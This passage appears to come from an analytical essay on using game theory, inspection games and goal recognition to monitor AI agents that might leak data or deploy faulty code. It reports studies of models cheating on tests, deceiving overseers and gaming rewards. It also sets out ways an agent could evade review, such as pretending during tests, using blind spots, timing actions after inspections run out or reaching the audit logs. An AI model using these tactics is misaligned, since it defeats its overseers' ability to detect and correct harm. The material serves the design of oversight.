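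The method identifies targets that the attacker would never choose. Suppose a single agent could either leak records or deploy unchecked code, and gets nothing if the reviewer catches it. The company knows that an uncaught leak is worth at most 2 to the agent and an uncaught deployment at least 5. If the company reviews exports 30% of the time and deployments 70%, the agent's expected gain is at most 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from a leak and at least 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from a deployment, so it will choose the deployment. The company loses 4 from an uncaught deployment, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Without knowing anything about the agent's payoffs, it could only guarantee an expected loss of at most 2.86.

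Kiekintveld and colleagues find the best schedule by setting a limit on the defender's loss and checking whether the available guards can keep the loss within it. Each target must either have enough protection to meet the limit or be so unattractive that the attacker will never choose it. They then raise or lower the limit and check again. The running time grows roughly with the square of the number of targets, whereas Bayesian games with many types are hard to solve in general. The method also gives fast approximate answers when the payoffs follow a continuous probability distribution, and in tests it gave better solutions than earlier methods.

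But these games start from a list of targets. A company monitoring an AI agent could list harms as its targets, such as records leaving the company or faulty code going live, and place its reviews at points that every route to a given harm must pass. Without such points, it would have to list every route, which nobody can do.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the regret rule to ranges. There are infinitely many possible payoffs, so their algorithm uses constraint generation, as the plan search does, but adds payoffs instead of plans. They also use regret to decide which payoffs an expert should investigate. Narrowing a range is useful only if it could change the schedule. In the example above, the schedule depends on the highest value a leak might have and the lowest value a deployment might have. Learning that a deployment is worth at most 50 to the agent would therefore change nothing, but learning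 that it is worth at least 50 would let the company review exports only 4% of the time and cut its expected loss from 1.2 to 0.16.

### An agent that chooses imperfectly

Even a company that knows the agent's payoffs may not be able to predict its choice. The usual model is called quantal response. In *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023), the adversary takes path τ with probability

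P(τ) = exp(U(τ)/μ) / Z,

where U(τ) is what the path is worth to it, μ measures how unreliable its choices are, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As μ approaches 0, the adversary always takes the best path.

Suppose the company has blocked uploads, and the agent values a leak at 5 but loses 6 by taking route 3. The route is then worth −1 to the agent, and doing nothing is worth 0, so a perfect optimiser would do nothing. With μ at 1, the agent still takes route 3 in 27% of cases, and the company's expected loss is 2.7. Blocking packages as well would cost the company another 3, slightly more than that loss. With μ at 3, the agent leaks in 42% of cases, which is often enough to justify the extra block.

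The formula's predictions also depend on how the company counts plans. If it counts ten ways of naming the package as ten separate plans, each worth −1, the predicted chance of a leak at μ = 1 rises from 27% to 79%, although nothing about the agent has changed. This is a serious weakness when nobody can list the plans. Grouping equivalent plans helps, but somebody has to decide which plans are equivalent.

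Mai and colleagues avoid listing every path by working backwards through the network, since all paths that reach a given point can use the same calculation for the rest of the route. Their search for the best defence may still stop at one that is better than similar defences but not the best overall, because the problem has many such solutions.

In *Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers* (2023), DuBois, Peper and Albert vary how far ahead the attackers think. In one example, attackers can reach a server by two paths, which succeed 10.2% and 9% of the time, and the defender can use only one of three security controls. A careless attacker takes the easier path, so the defender should protect that one. An attacker who expects this takes the other path, which calls for a different control. If three quarters of the attackers are careless and the rest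 think ahead, the third control is best.

DuBois and colleagues cite evidence that most people think no more than two or three steps ahead in this way, but that is no reason to expect the same limit in a language model, particularly one trained on descriptions of the method. Similarly, a company could estimate μ from an agent's past choices, but the estimate might not hold for the next model.

### An objective nobody listed

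DuBois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the defender knows every threat the attackers may consider. The worst-case rule needs a weaker form of this assumption. It protects against any mixture of leakers and deployers, but if an agent's objective leads it to delete the company's only backup, a reviewer who watches only exports and deployments will not catch the deletion.

Still, the worst-case rule in the review example used only the company's losses, not the value of a leak or a deployment to the agent. It therefore gives the same protection against an agent that leaks out of malice and one that uploads a file because its disk is full, provided the review would catch both. The company needs a complete list of harms more than a complete list of motives, and it knows more about those harms than about its agent's objective.

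If deleting the backup would cause a loss of 5, leaving it off the list exposes the company to that full loss. With all three harms on the list, the worst-case rule reviews exports 64% of the time, deletions 27% and deployments 9%, and the expected loss is at most 3.64 whichever harm the agent tries. That limit is higher than the 2.86 for two harms because the same reviewer must also cover the third.

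The company could also reserve a tenth of its reviews for steps chosen at random. In jobs of 30 steps, these random reviews would catch a given harmful step about once in 300 jobs, far too rarely to prevent much harm. But if agents caused the same unlisted harm in every job, reviewers would have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 jobs, and the company could then add it to the list. Reserving these reviews would raise the guarantee in the two-harm example from 2.86 to 3.14.

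### An agent that knows it is being studied

Learning the agent's payoffs can lower the company's losses, as the ranges showed, but it also gives the agent a reason to mislead the company. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers that consistently act as if they had different payoffs, so that the leader learns the wrong ones.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, work through a case with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on the first target and 1 from the second. A defender who knows this guards the first target three quarters of the time, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time equally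 between them. The attacker can then gain 1.5 on average by attacking the first target, and the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The defender cannot detect the pretence, because an attacker that really valued the targets equally could behave the same way.

They prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by making the defender learn the strategy that protects it best in the worst case. The defender could have worked out that strategy from its own losses, so it gains nothing by learning. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the concern to Stackelberg games in general. They show that a follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for deceiving the leader, even when there are infinitely many to choose from.

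A defender can reduce what an attacker gains by pretending if it decides in advance how it will respond to what it learns. In the example, it could guard the second target 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever the attacker appears to value the two targets equally. An attacker that really valued them equally would then attack the second target, so a pretender must attack it too. The pretender then gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have gained by being honest.

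This remedy works only if the pretender keeps pretending. Gan and colleagues assume that it does, because a sudden change of behaviour would alert the defender. That assumption is reasonable for a long series of small attacks. But if the agent wants to leak customer records, one leak may be enough for it, and the alert would come too late.

Suppose an agent behaves in tests as though a leak were worth no more than 2 to it, and the company responds by reviewing only 30% of exports. If the agent then leaks, it succeeds 70% of the time, and the company's expected loss is 7 instead of the 1.2 it had calculated. The company can limit this loss by relying less on the test results. If it reviews half of all exports regardless of those results, its expected loss is 2 if the tests were right and 5 if the agent was pretending.

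## When the prospect of being caught changes the plan

So far, a review has helped the company only by catching a leak. Reviews may also deter the agent from trying to leak, if it knows about them and would lose something by being caught. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on somebody who has a reason to break the rules. Melvin Dresher published an early example in 1962, in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of occasions. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance.

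### How likely a catch has to be

Let g be the agent's gain from a leak that nobody catches, L its loss from a leak that a review catches, and p the chance of a catch. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the leak doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g − pL ≤ 0, which means p ≥ g / (g + L).

Route 1 gains the agent 7. If L is also 7, the chance of being caught has to be at least 50%. L includes the 3 units of effort the agent has wasted, so the penalty itself is only 4.

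A company that doesn't know g can only calculate a range for the threshold. If g is between 2 and 12 and L is 6, the threshold is between 25% and 67%. Choosing 67% to be safe could lead to 2.7 times as many reviews as necessary.

With a penalty of 4, the three routes have different thresholds:

| Route | Gain if nobody catches it | Loss if a review catches it | Chance of a catch needed |
|---|---|---|---|
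| 1 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 29% |

Reviewing half of all uploads deters routes 1 and 2, and reviewing 29% of publications deters route 3. A single reviewer who can watch either uploads or publications in each job, but not both, can therefore deter all three routes and leave about a fifth of the jobs unreviewed. Against an agent that loses nothing by being caught, the same reviewer could stop only half the leaks. Even a penalty of 1 would be enough to deter all three routes, since the thresholds for uploads and publications would then be 7/11 and 4/11, which add up to 1.

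False alarms raise the threshold, because they also punish honest agents. If a review catches a leak with probability d and wrongly punishes honest work with probability f, then p here is the share of jobs reviewed, and it has to be at least

g / (d(g + L) − fL).

With g and L both 7, d at 90% and f at 20%, the company must review 63% of jobs instead of 50%.

### Why announcing the odds helps

Keeping the review rate secret may be no better than announcing it. Suppose each review costs the company 0.5 and prevents a leak that would cost it 10, and the company decides whether to review each job. If the agent never leaked, the company would stop reviewing, and then the agent would start leaking. The only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random. The agent leaks in 5% of jobs, so a review saves the company, on average, exactly what it costs. The company reviews half of the jobs, which is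 just enough that the agent gains nothing on average by leaking. The company loses an average of 0.5 per job, half of it on reviews and half from leaks that get through.

If the company instead publicly commits to reviewing slightly more than half of the jobs, the agent does best not to leak at all. The company's loss falls to about 0.25, although it reviews almost exactly as often as before. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), which generalises Dresher's game, finds the same pattern over a series of inspections. The inspector announces the same random schedule it would have used in secret, but the inspectee now obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. According to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), announcing the procedure also leads to legal behaviour when inspections produce false alarms, under reasonable assumptions.

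Without a commitment, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce leaks. Raising L from 7 to 21 lets the company cut its reviews to 25%, but the agent still leaks in 5% of jobs, because that figure depends only on the company's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when one model does the work and another earns rewards for catching its errors. Stronger penalties make the first model more honest, which gives the second less reason to check. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks, this cut the hallucinations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by up to 52%.

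A defender who announces the odds never does worse than in the equilibrium where the odds are secret, because it can always announce the strategy it would have used in secret. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) explains this result and adds that an attacker who knows the odds doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used schedules built on the Stackelberg model.

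The company may not know whether its agent has understood the announcement. In a large class of security games this doesn't matter, because the best announced strategy is also a best strategy against an attacker who cannot observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this equivalence often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as an agent could by starting an upload and a publication in the same job.

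As with the random checks discussed earlier, the agent must not learn in advance which jobs the company will review. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) found in *Blindfold* that even a silent audit can be detectable because it slows the agent's tools, though they did not show a language model exploiting the delay.

### Plans with many steps

A long plan gives reviewers more chances. If the company reviews 5% of steps at random and the reviewer notices half of the violations, each step carries a 2.5% chance of a catch. Over ten steps, the chance is

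1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

This is well below the 50% that route 1 requires when L is 7. The company would have to review 13% of steps instead of 5%, or raise L to about 24.

The calculation assumes that every step is incriminating, which is rarely true of a plan whose early steps look like repair work. If only the upload reveals the plan, the chance of catching it is 2.5%, however many steps come before. To reach 50% with this reviewer, the company would have to review every upload.

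It also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the reviewer recognises every step of half the possible plans and no step of the others. Reviewing all ten steps then catches 50% of plans, rather than the 99.9% it would catch if the mistakes were independent. An agent that knew which plans the reviewer misses would choose one of those, so the reviewer would catch none of its plans.

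### An agent that can stop midway

The 22% is the agent's chance of being caught, calculated before the first step. Once it has completed nine of the ten steps unnoticed, it faces only one more 2.5% chance of being caught and can still get the whole gain. Deterring the last step alone would require an L of at least 273. An agent that would never have started the plan might therefore finish it if it had already completed the first nine steps during ordinary repair work. This is a good reason to concentrate reviews on the last steps before the harm.

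An agent that can stop partway may also have less to lose. Suppose exporting the table accounts for 1 of route 1's cost of 3, and the agent learns after the export whether anyone will review the upload. If nobody will, it uploads the file. Otherwise it keeps the file as a backup and has lost only 1. Replacing L with 1 in the formula raises the threshold from 50% to about 88% (7/8).

Punishing the agent for the unfinished attempt would again deter it somewhat from exporting the table, but would weaken its reason to stop after exporting. If the penalty for exporting is as large as the penalty for leaking, an agent that has already exported the table and expects to be caught may as well leak it too.

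The agent may also wait for the inspections to run out. In von Stengel's result, the inspectee obeys the rules only while inspections remain. If the company plans five reviews for a job with ten uploads, and the agent can see each review happen, it can leak data in any upload after the fifth review without being caught. Tossing a coin for each upload requires the same number of reviews on average, but every upload still has a chance of being reviewed.

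### Contracts for actions nobody has listed

All these calculations require the company to know which steps to review. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies an employer who knows some but not all of the actions open to a worker. The employer judges each contract by the worst result that any unknown action could bring. Carroll proves that, under quite general conditions, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

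A short calculation shows why sharing works. Suppose the known action is an honest repair, worth y₀ to the company and costing the agent c₀ in effort, and the agent receives a share α of whatever value it produces. It can always earn αy₀ − c₀ by doing the repair. If it prefers some unknown action worth y, with effort c, then

αy − c ≥ αy₀ − c₀.

Effort cannot be negative, so αy is at least αy₀ − c₀, and the company keeps at least

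(1 − α)(y₀ − c₀/α).

If the repair is worth 16 and takes 4 units of effort, the best share is one half. The agent can then earn 4 from the repair after effort, so any plan it prefers must produce at least 8, and the company keeps at least 4. This guarantee holds without the company listing the alternatives. A fixed bonus for making the database fast would give no such guarantee, because the agent might earn it by deleting most of the records.

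*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that choosing at random among linear contracts can improve the employer's guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large amount. Unlike random inspection, this doesn't require the employer to commit to the odds.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), objects that Carroll's result assumes no action can severely harm the employer. A leak does severe harm, and the agent in our example also values it for its own sake. The calculation above holds only if the agent gains nothing from an action except its pay. An agent that wants the leak can do the repair, collect its share, and gain another 7 by taking route 1. If the company discovered the leak and deducted 5, half of its loss, from the agent's pay, the agent would still gain 2 from the leak.

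According to AISI, how best to trade off making harm less likely against keeping the model useful is an open problem. Until someone solves it, shared rewards seem better suited to dealing with shoddy work than with leaks, which still require blocks and reviews.

### What a language model could lose

A company can fine a supplier or dismiss an employee, but the meaning of L is much less clear for a language model. Stopping the agent is a loss to it only if it wants to finish the job or keep running. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this question by treating a penalty as a training update that makes the punished behaviour less likely. In their usage, a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it do that thing more often, whether or not it reasons about rewards.

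Unlike a threat, a training penalty can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't anticipate the penalty. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to recorded incidents involving autonomous AI, finds nothing in them that corresponds to deterrence by an anticipated penalty.

The formula also treats g as fixed, but a single sentence in the prompt can change a model's willingness to break a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required certified suppliers for large purchases. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and enforcement as weak, mentioning an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model, including GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that followed the rule in most other conditions. A company that had estimated g before the deadline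 was mentioned would have set its review rate far too low.

### Whether models weigh the odds

Experiments that vary only the stated chance of detection, while holding the penalty fixed, are hard to find. Much of the early interest dates from 2023, when Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated trading account. As Okamoto and colleagues recount, the model made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made deception less common but did not eliminate it.

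Okamoto and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing the threshold. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The prompt either mentioned no penalty or gave one of three combinations:

| Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Chance needed to deter an agent that only counts money |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | $2,400 | 100% |
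| Possible | $4,800 | 50% |
| Likely | $7,200 | 33% |

Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, followed a firmly worded rule every time when the prompt mentioned no penalty. It followed the rule only 34% of the time with an unlikely audit and the smallest fine, but 100% of the time with the strongest enforcement. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, fell from 100% to 48% with the same weak penalty. Five of the twelve models did not change.

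This fits an older finding about people. Parents at a group of day-care centres picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of being late. For some models, a company may therefore get better results from a rule with no penalty than from a rule with a weak penalty.

The results don't show how models respond to the probability of being caught on its own, because the audit and the fine always changed together and the prompt described the odds only in words. Each combination had at most 25 trials per model, so small differences are weak evidence. The task was a toner purchase, which has much lower stakes than a hidden plan to leak records.

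### One sentence about being watched

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested warnings on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model. Each programming task contained an altered test that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The model cheated by writing a special case for the altered test. Ghosh ran the same 60 tasks with different sentences added to the instructions:

| Added sentence | Tasks with a cheat |
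|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

On ordinary versions of the tasks, the model did about as well with the warnings as without them. Since a one-sentence warning also prevents most of the cheating, it is clearly worth adding.

It is less clear that the model was responding to the risk of being caught. The most effective sentence mentioned no observer, so the others may have worked by signalling that cheating was unwelcome. In an earlier round of the study, Sonnet and two other Claude models disclosed all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report, which would be odd if they were trying to avoid detection.

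Ghosh also gave the model a second command line, falsely described as unrecorded. If the warning had worked only through the risk of detection, some cheating should have moved there. The model cheated in 4 of 60 tasks and wrote none of those cheats through the second command line. By comparison, it cheated in 6 tasks when it had only the recorded command line and in 24 without any warning. This rules out a complete return to the level of cheating without a warning, but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a return half that large.

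These were short tasks, and the model often cheated within its first few turns. They provide little evidence about an agent that plans a leak over many steps and has already decided the leak is worth some risk. In a different kind of test, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often models acknowledged hints that had influenced the context of a question. Telling the models that somebody was observing their reasoning raised the rate only from 20.7% to 21.8%, which could easily be chance.

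### Whether models believe the threat

A stated review rate deters an agent only if the agent believes it. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, telling Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, that another company had been fined raised its compliance under weak enforcement from 8% to 92%, even though the odds in the prompt had not changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated nuclear crises between models. Opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and the few successful threats came from models that had already carried out earlier threats.

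*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies this to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected somebody to check their transcripts, but they watched other agents attack for days without consequence. The paper argues that the possibility of detection loses its effect unless agents sometimes see it happen. In its model, expecting an audit can even contribute to an attack if the agents can reach the records the auditors will use. A company that announces reviews therefore also has to keep its logs out of the agents' reach.

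The company could plant false customer records to make the threat real without waiting for an actual leak. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies an AI that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test, and argues that this uncertainty can both expose a misaligned agent and discipline it. If the company always catches a leak of planted records and never catches a real one, half of the apparent opportunities must be planted to deter route 1 when L is 7. An agent that recognises planted records half the time will leak whenever the odds among the records it has not recognised as planted favour leaking.

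### Training against the acts that reviewers catch

According to the formula, rare reviews with severe penalties deter as well as frequent reviews with mild ones. Route 1 is equally unattractive with a 50% chance of losing 7 and with a 5% chance of losing 133. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in training. They trained a small Qwen model with an imperfect scoring system that it could exploit. Random audits replaced some of the scores with more reliable ones and fined the model for the amount by which the original score was too high. The researchers set the chance of an audit at 2%, 5% or 20% and adjusted the fine to keep the product of the two constant.

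After training with 20% audits, judges preferred the model's answers to those of its original version 71.4% of the time. With 2% audits and fines ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rare, very large fine distorts training because a few examples dominate each update. The model's input never included the odds of an audit, so the experiment doesn't show how a deployed agent would respond to a warning. The models were also small, with only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

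Training can also teach a model to avoid the reviews instead of the harm. Wang and colleagues tried a targeted audit that checked an answer whenever two scoring systems disagreed by more than a set amount. The trained models produced slightly more answers just below that limit than expected, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found a larger shift among agents that could improve their results by cheating. The most open form of cheating, using the test data directly, fell from 84% to 57% of cases as disguised forms became more common. The study could not establish the cause.

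Selection alone could produce such a shift. Reviewers missed 3% of open cheating and 37.5% of one disguised form. Suppose 80 of 100 cheating runs are open and 20 take that disguised form, and training eliminates exactly the runs that reviewers catch. About 10 remain, and three quarters of them are disguised. Cheating has fallen by 90%, a real improvement, but the same reviewers would now catch a much smaller share of what is left.

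*Deviant Machines* warns that a training penalty may teach an agent to evade detection unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. The company could reserve one kind of review, such as a record of all outbound traffic, for detection and never train the agent on the results. It would then be unable to use training to correct some of the misbehaviour it finds, and would have to rely on blocks or a different model to prevent it.

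## Inferring the goal from the actions seen so far

A review schedule has to work against every type of agent the company might be running. Once a particular agent has started work, goal recognition uses its actions as further evidence to estimate what it is trying to achieve, without threatening it or looking inside the model.

In goal recognition, the observer writes a short list of candidate goals and works out how well each one explains the agent's actions so far. The observer does not try to recover the agent's payoffs, because many objectives fit the same behaviour.

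### From a list of plans to a list of goals

The older methods match the agent's actions against a plan library. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes some that treat the library as a grammar and parse a series of actions like a sentence. A library for the database might contain one recipe for a repair (find the slow query, back up the table, rebuild the index) and one for a leak (copy the records, upload the copy).

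*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) describes library methods as fast and accurate. But the library above would miss route 3, because neither of its recipes ends with a published package.

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. The observer supplies the starting state, the candidate goals and a model of the available actions, like the table of preconditions and effects in the search for dangerous plans. The planner then computes the routes to each goal, including route 3. Observers who already have a library can translate it into an action model using the method in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016).

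The 2009 method keeps a goal if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the same order. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. The three observed moves fit a 14-move plan for "tray" but no 14-move plan for "year" or "yeast", so the method keeps only "tray".

This test is too strict for the database. Suppose an honest repair takes 5 steps without an export and 7 with one, because the agent has to make the export and delete the file afterwards. The shortest repair then never includes an export, but the shortest leak does. The 2009 method would rule out the repair and classify any agent that exported a backup as trying to leak the records.

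### How much one export reveals

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced this yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each goal G, a planner finds the optimal plan that includes the observed actions O in order and the optimal plan that does not. An ordinary planner can do this if the model includes a marker that becomes true once all the observed actions have happened in order. The planner then solves for the goal twice, once requiring the marker to be true at the end and once requiring it to be false. Other actions may come between the observed ones, so the method also works when the observer has seen only part of what the agent did.

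The difference between the two costs is

Δ(G) = cost of G with O − cost of G without O,

and the likelihood of seeing O from an agent with goal G is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G))).

The constant β measures how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If the observed actions make the goal cheaper to reach, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. After one export, with β at 1, the database gives:

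| Goal | Cheapest plan with the export | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood of the export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Leak | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.73 |

Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the company's prior, which is the probability it gave to each goal before the agent started. If the prior for a leak is 1%, the probability after the export is

0.01 × 0.73 / (0.01 × 0.73 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 5.8%.

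A prior of 0.1% rises to about 0.6%, and a prior of 0.01% rises to about 0.06%. Under the costs used earlier, it is worth asking the user above 0.5% and halting the agent above 10%. The export therefore barely justifies asking the user if the prior is 0.1%, and the company should let the agent continue if the prior is 0.01%.

These figures also depend on β. A prior of 1% rises only to 2.3% with β at 0.5, but to 80% with β at 3. Ramírez and Geffner require only that β be positive, so the company has to choose a value. For honest agents, it can avoid relying on β by counting how often they export the table. If they do so in 40% of repairs, the likelihood for the repair should be 0.40 instead of 0.12, and the probability of a leak after an export is 1.8%. The company has few or no recorded leaks to count, so it still needs the planner to estimate how likely an export is when the agent intends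 a leak.

The formula also does not account for the number of plans, because it compares only the best plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a likelihood of 25%, but the formula gives 50%. But counting ten names for the same package as ten separate plans does not change the result, although it did in the quantal response model.

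### What the next actions do

The monitor updates its estimate by running the planner again on the longer sequence. Suppose every repair includes rebuilding an index, which costs 2 and does nothing for a leak. With β at 1 and a prior of 1%, the probabilities are:

| Actions seen | Δ for repair | Δ for leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 2 | −1 | 5.8% |
| Export, then index rebuild | 2 | 2 | 1.0% |
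| Export, then upload of the exported file | 4 | −1 | 29% |

The index rebuild returns the probability to its starting value, because an agent that wanted only a leak would have wasted 2 units of effort on the index, just as an honest agent would have wasted 2 on the export.

After the upload, the probability is still only 29%, although the records have already left the company. With β at 1, the formula allows for a lot of wasted effort, such as an honest agent uploading a file for no reason. A rule against unapproved transfers would have blocked the upload without estimating the agent's goal.

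Multiplying the likelihood for the export by a separate likelihood for the upload would count the export twice, because the agent cannot upload the file without exporting it first. This would wrongly raise the probability from 29% to 72%.

The agent may also want both a repair and a leak. Ramírez and Geffner point out that a planner can treat the combination as one more goal, whereas a library may have no recipe for it. Suppose the company replaces "leak" on its list with "repair and leak", again with a prior of 1%. The export raises the probability to 5.8% as before, but the index rebuild lowers it only to 4.1%, because an agent that wants both needs the index too. This combination is the more realistic threat, since an agent that never repaired the database would soon attract attention.

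The goal that seems most likely can change several times before the agent finishes. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent takes a winding path across a grid towards one of six destinations. Three destinations seem most likely until the third step, and two do after the seventh. The true destination is clearly the most likely only after the eleventh. A company that halted the agent as soon as one goal seemed most likely would often be acting on the wrong goal.

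### Tests on recorded plans

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six sets of problems, including one about computer intrusion. A hacker could take nine kinds of action on each of up to 20 machines, and the observer had 15 candidate goals on average. When the observer had seen only 10% of the hacker's actions, the method always rated the true goal most likely, but an average of 1.8 goals tied for that rating. When the observer had seen half of the actions, the method always rated the true goal more likely than any other. A fast planner that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan took about four seconds per problem.

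These results are less relevant to early warning than they seem. The observed actions were a random sample from the whole plan, so the 10% could include the hacker's last action. A monitor that has seen only the first 10% of a plan has much less evidence of the goal. The hacker also always followed an optimal plan. Every candidate goal was an attack, so the test measured how well the method distinguishes one attack from another, but a company mainly needs to distinguish an attack from honest work.

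### Faster methods

Finding the exact costs is PSPACE-complete, and the monitor needs two for each goal every time the agent acts. Faster methods avoid full planning by using landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, calculate what share of each goal's landmarks the agent has reached and keep the goals with the highest share. In their example, an agent may be spelling "bed", "deb", "ear" or "red" with blocks. After the agent puts E on D, the method keeps "bed" and "red".

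Leaking the customer records has two obvious landmarks: a copy of the records exists, and a copy is outside the company. An export reaches the first, so the method counts the leak as half complete. If the landmarks of a repair are finding the slow query, rebuilding the index and passing a speed test, an agent that has only exported the records as a backup has reached none of them. Because the method ignores how rare leaks are, it would rank the leak first. It is better suited to narrowing a long list of goals before a slower method calculates probabilities.

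Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programming, a fast way to find the smallest value of a sum under a set of constraints. They ignore the order of the actions and ask only how often a plan must use each one. If Y(a) is the number of times the plan uses action a, and c(a) is its cost, the program minimises

Σ c(a) Y(a).

The plan must use each action at least as often as the observer saw it, and must include at least one action that reaches each landmark. For a leak after one export, the program selects one export and one upload, which gives the correct cost of 3. The program never overestimates the cost, but on larger problems it may underestimate it because the selected actions may have no workable order.

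In tests on more than 8,000 problems, Meneguzzi and colleagues compared the goals each method selected with a reference set calculated by exhaustive planning. They scored each method by dividing the number of goals in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Method | Efficient agent, clean record | Inefficient agent, clean record | Inefficient agent, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning (the 2010 method) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
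| Landmarks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Linear programming | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Inefficient plans hardly affected the scores. Noise had a much larger effect, especially on the 2010 method, which is designed to account for every action in the record. The noisy records contained about one random action, not part of the agent's plan, for every five real observations. The linear program could ignore some observations, and the researchers had given it the expected number of wrong ones.

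A language-model agent's log may be accurate and still resemble these noisy records, because such agents often run commands that turn out to be useless. A company would have to estimate how common these commands are before it could set how many the linear program should ignore.

The landmark method was by far the fastest, but when given only 10% of the actions in clean records from efficient agents, it scored 0.37, while the other two methods scored 0.71. The article claims that linear programming is twice as fast as the 2010 method, but its own tables show the opposite. On the clean records from efficient agents, linear programming took 0.63 seconds on average and the 2010 method took 0.29.

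### Errors in the action model

All these methods compare costs or landmarks from a model of what the agent can do. If the model omits a route, the estimates can be wrong even for agents that don't use it. Suppose the agent could also leak the records by pasting them into an error report, at a cost of 2. An agent that wanted a leak would then have less reason to export the table. Including the error report in the model lowers the probability of a leak after the export from 5.8% to 2.2%, though the company then has another route to guard.

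Pereira deals with two kinds of imperfect model. In the first, the observer marks some preconditions and effects as possible instead of certain. The company could mark "the records are outside" as a possible effect of sending an error report, and the recognition method would consider that possible effect when it looks for landmarks. In the second, a program learns from past data how actions change the world, and the recognition method has to work despite errors in what the program learned.

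The 2010 method also assumes that every action has a definite effect and that the agent and the observer both know the starting state. Ramírez and Geffner remove these restrictions in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, so the method can handle actions that sometimes fail and an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. But the agent and observer must still share a model of everything except the goal. If a language-model agent wrongly believes that a public storage service is private and uploads data to it, an observer who knows the service is public would think the agent meant to expose the data.

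### Acting to learn more

In active goal recognition, the monitor chooses where to look instead of only watching. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one sensor on a map with two possible destinations. A sensor at a point on the way to both would almost certainly detect the agent but would reveal little about where it is going. It is better to put the sensor on a path that leads to only one destination. If the sensor detects nothing, that is evidence for the other destination.

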